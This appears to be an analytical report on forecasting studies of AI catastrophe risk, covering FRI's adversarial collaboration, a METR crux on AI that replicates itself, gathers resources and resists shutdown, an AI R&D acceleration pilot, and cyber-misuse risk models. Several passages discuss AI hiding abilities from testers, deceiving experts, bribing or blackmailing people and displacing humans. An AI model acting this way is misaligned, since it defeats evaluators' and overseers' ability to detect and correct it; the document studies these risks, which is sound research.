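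The debate had little effect on either group's estimates. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could describe the other's best arguments much as the other group did, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

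### Scoring a question by what its answer would change

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information. In their example, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. The participant's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by probability, these two estimates must average to the current 25%, and they do (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). The average shift is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points.

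FRI preferred a logarithmic measure, because many of its forecasters work with fractions of a percent. Call the catastrophe U and the crux C, and write ¬C for the crux not happening:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(¬C) × KL(P(U|¬C), P(U))

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, KL(p, q) is how much higher someone who believes p expects to score by forecasting p instead of q. With base-10 logarithms, KL is 0.0536 for the illustrative participant's move to 6.2% and 0.0025 for the move to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or roughly 0.0127.

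That number is hard to interpret alone, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the score of a perfect question, one whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe happens. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, the perfect question scores 0.244. The illustrative crux therefore scores about 5% as high as the perfect question, close to the median concerned participant's best question (5.3%). The median skeptic's best question scored 9.5%.

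Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Before the division, their formula still scores the second move nearly nine times as high. Without that step, almost anything a skeptic could learn would look trivial compared with what a worried person could learn.

Forecasters with low estimates of catastrophe also can't consistently think a finding that would sharply raise those estimates is likely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and would move to 5% on seeing a certain result can give that result at most a 2% chance, because otherwise their estimate would already be above 0.1%.

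Among questions that resolve by 2030, the one with the highest value to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates. The skeptics cared most about whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. These questions are good cruxes but poor capability thresholds, because a forecaster would learn from them that trusted people had seen something important, but not what it was.

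### AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown

The strongest crux about capability concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Participants forecast whether, by 31 December 2030, METR or a group with similar aims would conclude that the most advanced models have three abilities. The models must be able to make detailed, workable plans for duplicating themselves without direct human help, gather the money, computing power or other resources they need, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. Evaluators must show these abilities in real conditions or close simulations, and they decide what counts as effective by their own standards.

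| Median forecast | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, if evaluators reach the conclusion | 25% | 1% |
| The same, if they don't | 22.8% | 0.10% |

FRI asked participants for the first three figures and calculated the fourth from them. Each figure is a separate median, so the four in a column may not describe any one participant.

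The finding would multiply the median skeptic's estimate by ten. Skeptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments about what AI will want, but this would be a demonstration. One skeptic, whom the report calls Kim, would go from 0.02% to 5%, reasoning that a single mistake or grudge could then release an AI "virus" that nobody could hunt down. Gus, another skeptic, would go from 0.5% to 5%, because the result would mean that people were building systems that are hard to control and moving toward independence.

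The concerned group's median would not change after a positive finding, but some individual estimates would move a lot in both directions. Five concerned participants would raise theirs by 5 to 20 percentage points, mostly because they would expect dangerous AI sooner. Two would lower theirs, including Ume, who would go from 60% to 3%. Ume argued that an AI able to do all three things would reveal this to testers only if it were aligned, or if it were clever enough to pass the tests but too foolish to hide its abilities. Others in the group thought a positive result would at least prove that the evaluations worked, or would push governments to act.

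A single capability finding can make forecasters more worried about AI and more confident in the people monitoring it, and a conditional forecast combines both effects. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could take the condition to mean either the effect of the event itself or everything the event would reveal about the world in 2030. They believe most chose the second interpretation. But determining whether self-replication makes catastrophe feasible requires forecasts of the event's own effect.

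Participants also disagreed about how demanding the question was. James, a skeptic, pointed out that the abilities might be present "in a very weak" form, and that the question doesn't require the AI to harm anyone or improve itself. Eve, another skeptic, thought safety organisations had strong incentives to announce that the criteria had technically been met. Zoe and Stella, from the concerned group, thought avoiding shutdown was by far the hardest of the three abilities, because copies running on rented cloud computers leave logs that investigators can follow. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong complained that "evading deactivation" could mean either that surviving copies start new ones when somebody deletes one, or that the AI breaks into secured private computing clusters and runs there in a decentralised way, which would take a team of human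 engineers. Two people could therefore give this question the same probability with quite different capability levels in mind.

As of October 2026, the deadline is more than four years away, and the question cannot be answered no until then. The answer is yes only if an evaluation group concludes that leading models have all three abilities, so an AI agent escaping from a test environment would not be enough. The 22 forecasters made their forecasts in spring 2023, weeks after GPT-4 came out, so they show how the finding would have changed the forecasters' estimates at that time.

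### Why the answer would close so little of the gap

To measure whether a question would bring two people together, Rosenberg and colleagues used a second score, the value of discrimination. It compares how far apart the two are now with how far apart they should expect to be once they know the answer:

D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C happens + P(¬C) × D if it doesn't]

Here a and b are the two people's estimates of the risk. They will usually also disagree about P(C), so FRI pools their probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive score means the crux is convergent, and a negative score means it would push the two people further apart.

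Pairing each skeptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. The replication question, in its ten-minute or one-hour version, was the best convergent crux for 49 of them, and the next most frequent question was best for only seven. FRI illustrates the replication question's effect using the pair with the median score as a share of the maximum.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
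|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The pooled chance of the finding is 22.2%. On the logarithmic scale, the pair's disagreement is now 0.493, and it would rise to 0.696 after a positive finding or fall to 0.401 after a negative one. The expected disagreement is 0.466, 5.35% lower than today's. Applying that percentage to the 22.7-point gap gives FRI's headline number, a reduction of 1.22 points. Weighting the two future gaps by probability in plain percentage points instead gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

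A positive finding would widen the gap between Blake's and Yael's estimates of catastrophe, because Yael's would rise and Blake's would hardly change with either result. Almost all the expected narrowing comes from the other outcome, in which years pass without evidence of these abilities and Yael's estimate falls slightly.

The effect has to be small because nobody can coherently expect news to shift their own estimate up or down on average. Anyone who did should shift it now. By Yael's figures, the expected gap after the question resolves is still 22.7 points. Blake expects it to shrink to about 20.9, but only because Blake thinks the finding is half as likely as Yael does. FRI's number is a compromise between those two expectations.

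For a finding to settle an argument, the two sides must agree on what it would mean and disagree on how likely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues invent an example in which one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%. Both agree that AI-driven explosive growth by 2030 would make extinction very likely, and they differ only over whether the growth will come, so learning the answer would remove almost their entire disagreement. The example counts against the paper's remark that if a question existed that would greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Blake and Yael disagree about both the meaning of a finding and its likelihood, but far more about its meaning. After the same finding, one would put the risk at 0.22% and the other at 30.5%.

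The question would remove more of the disagreement between forecasters who differ more about how likely the finding is. Flint, a skeptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, from the concerned group, gave it 55%. For them the question would remove about 23% of the disagreement, chiefly because Riley's estimate of catastrophe would fall from 30% to 24% if the answer were no. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated that, if the concerned group were right about how likely each event is, the median skeptic would learn about 120 times more from the replication question than skeptics expect.

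### Other demonstrations of ability

The other capability questions got ten minutes each, and so did a first version of the replication question.

| Finding by 2030 | Chance (concerned / skeptical) | Concerned estimate if yes / if no | Skeptical estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown (ten-minute version) | 40% / 1% | 20% / 12% | 0.25% / 0.15% |
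| AI, unasked, writes software better at writing AI software, and deploys it | 10% / 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| Computing power needed for a top result in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| AI proves able to deceive human experts over a sustained period | 15% / 5% | 18% / 21.3% | 0.22% / 0.10% |
| AI can direct a robot to build a complex scale model car from instructions | 20% / 5% | 25% / 20% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
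| AI can reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Impressive feats would do little to change forecasts. Both groups thought it more likely than not that AI would write long programs flawlessly by 2030, but the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would be the same whether or not it did. The two findings that would raise both groups' estimates most, in the second and third rows, would be signs that AI has begun to improve itself. Cotra, Krueger and Hubinger likewise told McLean in interviews that AI research was the ability to watch.

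Some questions probably failed because of their wording. Many participants thought the danger depended on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AIs with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as getting resources and avoiding shutdown. But four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it would not have changed the median person's estimate in either group. Ume thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. The replication question covers much the same idea, but an AI would need real ability to meet its criteria.

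A worse problem is that these figures are unstable. FRI asked twice about "escalating warning shots", meaning two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said they would raise their estimate to 37% if this happened. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Answers to other questions may well have shifted too if FRI had asked them twice. Participants also did not perfectly predict what would change their estimates. The concerned group mostly expected AI policies to make little difference, but three of them lowered their estimates within the eight weeks and gave a policy response as the reason.

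Samples of 11 add more noise. When FRI repeatedly resampled its groups at random, the concerned group's top two or three questions kept their ranks, but the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely due to chance.

### Agreement on powerful AI, and a 405-year gap

The groups nearly agreed on how capable AI will become. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by more than 60% of a panel of American economists. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance of this by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

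These figures allow a rough calculation that is not in the study. If a skeptic gives powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100 and existential catastrophe a 0.12% chance, the risk given powerful AI is at most 0.12 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.13%, even if every such catastrophe required powerful AI. For the concerned group, whose final estimate of catastrophe was 20%, the maximum is about 23%. Both results are approximate because the medians may come from different people. Anyone who adopted a risk limit of 1% and trusted the skeptics would conclude that AI better than people at nearly all cognitive work is well below the capability threshold.

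The median skeptic's estimate after a positive replication finding was 1%, roughly eight times that ceiling. Such a finding by 2030 would mean that dangerous abilities had appeared early and in a form that resists control. An AI that outperforms people in 95% of domains could presumably also copy itself, but it might not arrive until 2095, and it could stay in data centres doing what people ask.

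FRI then asked participants by what year, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, and was at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never", and one person in each group gave no answer. Some participants did not regard such a displacement as bad. That must be part of why the median concerned participant could expect displacement by 2045 and still give an 80% chance of no existential catastrophe this century.

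The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting centuries to pass between the arrival of powerful AI and AI being in charge. They expect a "long tail" of important jobs to still need people after AI can do 95% of cognitive work, just as self-driving cars handle most driving but still struggle with the rest. Some cited Moravec's paradox, that machines tend to find abstract reasoning easier than the movement and perception that come naturally to people. AI might therefore master office work long before it had the physical abilities to gain power over land, factories and raw materials. Another reason was that AI might run short of useful training data. Two skeptics said in follow-up interviews that they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. Others thought that powerful AI might exist but go largely unused, because of its cost or because people decided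 against using it. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of that outcome by 2100 was 20.4%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

Participants on the concerned side doubted that physical ability was needed. Quentin suggested that an AI could act through people, by bribery or blackmail if necessary, and that it might do much of what mattered entirely through computer systems. If Quentin is right, an AI could pass the threshold for a takeover while still unable to do simple physical tasks.

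FRI's robotics question tested the wrong ability. Seeing AI direct the assembly of a model Ferrari would barely change the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe. Flint gave the demonstration a 75% chance and would have kept an estimate of 1.1% whether or not it happened. Assembling one kit is weak evidence that AI could run power stations and chip factories without people. That ability is closer to what the skeptics had in mind and to what Daniel Filan described in McLean's interviews, but no one wrote a question about it.

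The groups' estimates are closer over a longer period and a wider range of harms. FRI asked about extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in well-being below 4 out of 10 in the median country. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen within a thousand years, and the median skeptic gave 30%. Before 2100, the figures were 35% and 7.6%. Much of the disagreement is over when AI becomes dangerous, and questions that resolve by 2030 cover only the first few years of the period in dispute.

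Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics preferred precedents and demonstrations. One reader of FRI's summary suggested that this difference may follow from the positions themselves, since somebody who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen, while somebody who expects more of the same can point to the past. If so, better arguments would not help much, and capability tests are among the few things that could change a skeptic's estimate.

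### Better questions from interviews

FRI's other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tried to find better cruxes by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 at any time before then with AI as a proximate cause. They then named events that they thought at least 10% likely and that would substantially shift this estimate, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had already happened. Linking these events produces a tree of conditional forecasts.

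McCaslin and colleagues wrote 75 precise forecasting questions from the answers. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts. For comparison, the researchers used the ten AI questions with the most participants on two popular forecasting platforms.

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that result was not statistically significant because there were so few forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues recognise that the comparison was a little unfair, because people write platform questions about events that interest them for their own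 sake and not as signs of extinction.

The best interview question was worth 6.3% of the maximum. It was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffective response, and it doesn't resolve until 2050. The second-best, worth 3.6%, was whether "administrative disempowerment" would occur by 2030, for example if AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election or froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. The next three concerned the revenue of the deep learning industry (1.7%), an AI that its developers must try to disable after it seeks power (1.6%), and the feasibility of pathogens that could cause extinction (1.4%).

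None of these five directly tests what AI can do. The question about disabling an AI comes closest, since the qualifying behaviour includes hacking, seizing weapons and copying itself, but it depends on what the AI did and how its makers responded. An AI with quite modest abilities could bring about administrative disempowerment if a government gave it the records and the authority, much as a military AI in Nora Belrose's scenario could take over without first acquiring any power. In the most informative event on the list, a great many people have already died, so it is useless as an early warning.

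Capability questions were still common. "Acceleration", the category nearest to capability, made up 36% of the topics McCaslin and colleagues assigned to the 75 questions, against 20% for alignment and 20% for harms caused by AI. On the platforms, acceleration made up 48% and harms only 7%. Yet the capability milestones that attract the most forecasters there gave these eight forecasters very little information about extinction. A famous bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test scored 0.27% of the maximum, and a question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%.

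Experts and superforecasters may value different findings, though the evidence is thin. McCaslin and colleagues report that superforecasters leaned towards questions about concrete harms, while experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. But in their list of takeaways, they name alignment and concrete harms as the experts' favourites and leave out capabilities. One question the experts found informative combines an ability with a propensity. It asks whether, by 2070, there will still be no system that answers hard questions across many subjects, programs very well and also passes the best available tests of alignment. The experts were all highly concerned about AI, with an average estimate of extinction risk of 17%, and the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, so we cannot tell from the study whether expertise or worry explains their different preferences.

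## What do forecasters expect once AI can do AI research?

In 2025 METR and FRI asked forecasters about AI that improves itself, the prospect that had stood out in the adversarial collaboration. They described hypothetical results on tests of AI research, so that real tests could show whether the scenario had occurred, and asked how fast AI would progress afterwards and how likely extreme events would become.

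### Why AI research might be a threshold of its own

Several of McLean's interviewees feared that an AI that can do AI research might soon help build far stronger systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario that starts with the equivalent of a hundred thousand expert AI researchers, a workforce that then doubles repeatedly. In that case, a misalignment scenario that needs a far more capable system might become feasible in a year or two instead of a decade. People would also have less time to learn how each generation of AI tends to behave before the next one arrived. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, decades of progress could happen in years if each advance in automated research helps bring about the next.

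AI companies have already written thresholds for AI's ability to do AI research. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Anthropic's refers to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. Because Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress and OpenAI's concerns a model's usefulness, comparing them requires judging how much faster research would go with a model that meets OpenAI's threshold.

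That is harder than it sounds. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe two feedback loops. Better algorithms make the next improvements easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps researchers find those improvements. Call the quality of algorithms A, the speed at which they improve Ȧ, and the capability of AI C. The strength of the two loops together is

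E = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A)

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity rises when the second rises by 1%. Progress speeds up without more people or more computing power only if E is above 1. With hypothetical values of 0.4 for the first term, 0.5 for the second and 0.8 for the third, E is 0.8, so the growth rate would fall even though AI would greatly help researchers.

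Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration, using an index that combines many test results into one scale. They found that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for this to happen. Since coding agents came out, the figure has been about 9%, though it has been rising. The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI speeds engineers up, which may be too high. In METR's early-2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026).

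Sarma and colleagues add that automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace, so even a rapid rise in AI's share of the research wouldn't prove that a takeoff had begun.

### Six years of progress in two

METR published the pilot, which had eight "experts" and ten superforecasters, in August 2025. It invited the experts for their technical research experience in AI or their experience forecasting AI progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine learning research. METR does not claim that they represent AI experts in general. With so few participants, one person's change of mind can move a median a long way, and METR calls some of the combined figures fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

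The main question was about effective compute, which combines two ways developers can improve an AI: using more computing power and finding algorithms that make better use of it. Growth in effective compute is how many times the older model's computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model with algorithms from the older model's time, given about three months to adapt them. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Ajeya Cotra used the idea before the pilot, in a 2020 report on when AI might match the human brain, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts.

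Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the factor it grew by in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. METR calls this a threefold acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the increase between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which came out about four years apart, at around a millionfold. At that rate, effective compute would grow a billionfold in six years. A threefold acceleration would fit that growth into two years, raising the yearly factor from about 32 to about 32,000.

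No single test works for both GPT-2 and a model from 2028, so METR and FRI left it to a hypothetical panel of experts to decide whether two models perform equally well. The panel would use test results and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. Forecasters therefore had to predict both AI progress and how the panel would judge it.

The pilot's low figures may also partly reflect when forecasters expected progress to speed up, because the question had a deadline. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to start by the beginning of 2027. METR describes the hypothetical test results as ones that AI would achieve by 2027. If AI achieved them halfway through that year, the last possible period would already include six months of slower progress. A forecaster who was sure that automated research would triple the pace from 2030 onwards would have had to answer close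 to 0%.

METR also described the acceleration informally as three years of recent improvement, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. The formal question used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, so the informal version would be harder to satisfy for anyone who thought AI had been improving faster in the later period. METR saw signs in participants' written reasons that they had interpreted its concepts differently.

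### Month-long projects and day-long tests

The medians for a threefold acceleration were as follows.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI scores above human level on RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more skeptical |

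Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. They expected any speed-up to come mostly from improvements that developers make to a model after its main training run.

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as fine-tuning GPT-2, that each take a person about a day. A score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code, and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The hypothetical result was 1.4, which one participant said was roughly the average of the best human scores.

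Most participants would have learned little from this result, because they already expected it. Suppose a forecaster gives the acceleration an 8% chance and the score a 90% chance. Seeing the score can then raise her estimate to at most 8.9% (8 ÷ 0.9). Participants also doubted that the test measured the right thing. One argued that developers would end up training for it, even unintentionally. Another thought that novelty and open-ended planning matter a lot for speeding up research and that RE-Bench hardly tests them.

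If AI succeeded on month-long projects, the superforecasters' median probability of the acceleration would more than double, from 8% to 18%. If one person gave both forecasts, that person must have thought such success at most 44% likely. The experts' median barely changed, which is odd given that they thought an AI able to replace researchers would probably bring about the acceleration. They may have thought that an AI could succeed at single projects and still be unable to replace the people who choose and combine them. They may also have already expected AI to succeed on such projects, or individual changes may have cancelled out.

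The summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* omits this difference. It gives the two starting medians, then says forecasters' estimates rose to 18%, which is true only of the superforecasters.

The pilot found that superforecasters and experts nearly agree about what would follow if AI could compete with people on month-long projects, so much of their disagreement about acceleration must be about whether AI will have this ability in time. The gap between their forecasts shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5 if AI succeeds. METR concluded that seeing whether AI succeeds "resolves most of their disagreement", but the gap could widen if AI fails. If both groups gave success a 25% chance, failure would have to lower the superforecasters' forecast to about 4.7% and leave the experts' near 19.8%, a gap of about 15 points. The average gap over the two outcomes would still be 12 points.

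### From faster progress to extreme events

In the second half of the pilot, which covered the consequences, participants estimated the chances of four extreme events. The indicators for these events included the world's energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

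The forecasters then repeated their estimates, assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. Both groups' estimates rose by similar proportions, which widens the gap in percentage points. If both groups tripled their estimates, for example, 18% would become 54% and 0.5% would become 1.5%.

The two groups' forecasts differed partly because they imagined different things. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and thought AGI would massively change energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use so much, because they expected technical and physical obstacles and human intervention.

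This difference is large enough to change where someone would set a capability threshold. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if the acceleration happens, and a superforecaster thinks there is a 1% chance. Given the pilot's figures for month-long projects, the risk from faster progress is about 10% for the expert and about 0.2% for the superforecaster. With a risk limit of 1%, the expert would want a company to treat the ability to do month-long projects as past the threshold and the superforecaster would not, although they agree about how that ability would affect research. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration disagreed in much the same way about powerful AI.

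The events are also poor stand-ins for a misalignment catastrophe. METR chose them as robust signs of extremely rapid growth or of instability. Energy use could double in a year because of a beneficial economic boom, and a takeover that left power stations running might not show up in the figures. The events are very demanding as well. The world uses energy at a rate of roughly 20,000 gigawatts, and forecasters on a later FRI panel expected all the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by 2030, about half a percent of that, so running more AI could not alone double energy consumption in a year. AI would have to transform factories, transport and construction at an unprecedented speed, and a superforecaster can think that absurd while being quite worried about AI in other ways.

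### A larger panel on automated research

METR called the pilot suggestive and wanted to understand the disagreement over harm before repeating the survey with more people. No such repeat seems to have appeared. The nearest thing to a follow-up is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people regularly. The panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

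The Forecasting Research Institute designed the panel's fourth wave, conducted in November and December 2025, around the idea that AI might improve AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mostly highlights forecasts of things that would probably change if this happened. For example, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

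That was a smaller jump than it looks, because the hard set then had 15 problems and 33% of them is five. A commenter on FRI's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. Panellists also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

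The other forecasts in that wave suggest that the experts do not expect research companies to change drastically soon. The median expert thought that new hires with up to a year's experience would remain near 7% of all new hires at the largest technology companies until 2040. The median expert also gave a 5% chance that there would be three companies worth $10 billion each with no more than five employees by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. FRI did not tie these questions to any test result, so they are less informative than the pilot about what a given ability would lead to. Hiring and valuations also depend on much besides AI, and some panellists attributed the high valuations to a bubble.

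LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, came closer to the pilot's second link. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population over a five-year period. The median expert said 2% if AI had progressed slowly by 2030 and was only a capable assistant, and 10% if progress had been rapid and AI matched or surpassed the best people at both cognitive and physical work. The rapid scenario assumes AI far more capable than one that can do month-long research projects, and the survey had no questions about the levels in between.

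In the same wave, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and experts gave 62%. The outcomes that superforecasters doubted in the pilot were much more extreme.

### Which hypothetical results AI had reached by autumn 2026

AI has passed the human baseline on RE-Bench, but no published score seems to have reached the pilot's 1.4. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 1.13, which Gemini 3 Pro achieved on five of the seven problems. Newer models may well have passed 1.4. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists METR's runs only as passes and fails, with a pass rate of 35% for Gemini 3 Pro and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in 2026. These rates cannot be converted to the pilot's scale. Either way, few forecasters would have changed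 their minds about acceleration.

Epoch AI's post also reviews forecasts about AI in 2025 that 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, had made a year earlier. Their median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, almost exactly right. But they expected the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise to make biological or chemical weapons. Forecasters who predict test scores well may be much worse at predicting the real-world effects of AI, which is where the pilot's groups disagreed most.

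Nobody has shown AI beating researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, and the best evidence suggests that it does not. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes a test in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers. Over six days it did a good deal of the engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers. Two papers are a small sample, and six days of an agent's time aren't equivalent to six days of a person's. Scores on tidier tests have risen sharply, with the best result on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, going from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. The agent's failure on the open-ended problems fits the participants' suspicion that tidier tests leave out much of what research requires.

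The length of the tasks that AI can finish gives a rough idea of how far it still has to go. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in May 2026 METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with finishing software tasks that take an expert about three hours, 80% of the time. Reaching tasks that take a working month, or about 160 hours, would require that length to double between five and six times. If it doubles every seven months, the average since 2019, AI would get there in late 2029. If it doubles every four months, AI would get there in spring 2028. Both dates are probably too early for the pilot's condition, because software tasks with a clear finish are easier than open-ended research.

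No panel of experts has agreed that AI can replace human researchers. LEAP's panellists have forecast when most of them will agree that AI outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical job, which is a broader claim. The median expert's forecast was 2050.

The acceleration counts only if its two-year period begins by January 2027. If AI masters month-long projects in 2028, the pilot's question will probably resolve as "no" a few months later, before anyone could see whether this ability had tripled the pace of progress.

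## How do expert panels turn test scores into risk estimates?

METR's forecasters had to get from a research test score to the chance of a global disaster in one or two steps, which hid much of their disagreement. Researchers who study AI misuse divide the route into smaller steps and ask experts about each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most developed version of this approach. The team, from the research organisation SaferAI, has tried it in depth only on cyberattacks in which people use AI as a tool. The AI in these scenarios does what its user wants, so the resulting risk figures are not estimates of misalignment risk, but the work is still the best available example of a panel connecting test results to harm.

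### Splitting up a ransomware attack

The researchers first choose scenarios. In cybersecurity, there are about 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and the researchers keep those that are realistic, common in past records and likely to be affected by AI. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

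They write each scenario as a product:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if the attacker gets through every stage, such as breaking in, gaining administrator rights and encrypting the victim's files. Experts estimate the chance of getting through each stage, assuming that the attacker got through the one before. The product of these estimates is the overall chance of success.

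The researchers next set a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. In the scenario of ransomware attacks on small businesses, they assume 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. About 6.4% succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. That makes 128 successful attacks and roughly $102 million in damage a year.

Some of these inputs are weak. The share of victims who pay is about 30% or well over half, depending on the source, and the researchers used 30%. But they could check the result against the real world. Their figures imply that each member of a ten-person group brings in about $210,000 a year in ransom before costs, which is believable. For the estimated 3,000 people in the business, that comes to about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024.

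A cybersecurity expert also reviews each baseline. To test this step, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The test was fairly easy, because they had warned him that some values might be false and had cut one probability from 90% to 25%. They had raised another from 50% to 85%, which he called a little high, suggesting 60%. Such a reviewer will probably catch gross errors, but his approval doesn't show that the remaining numbers are accurate.

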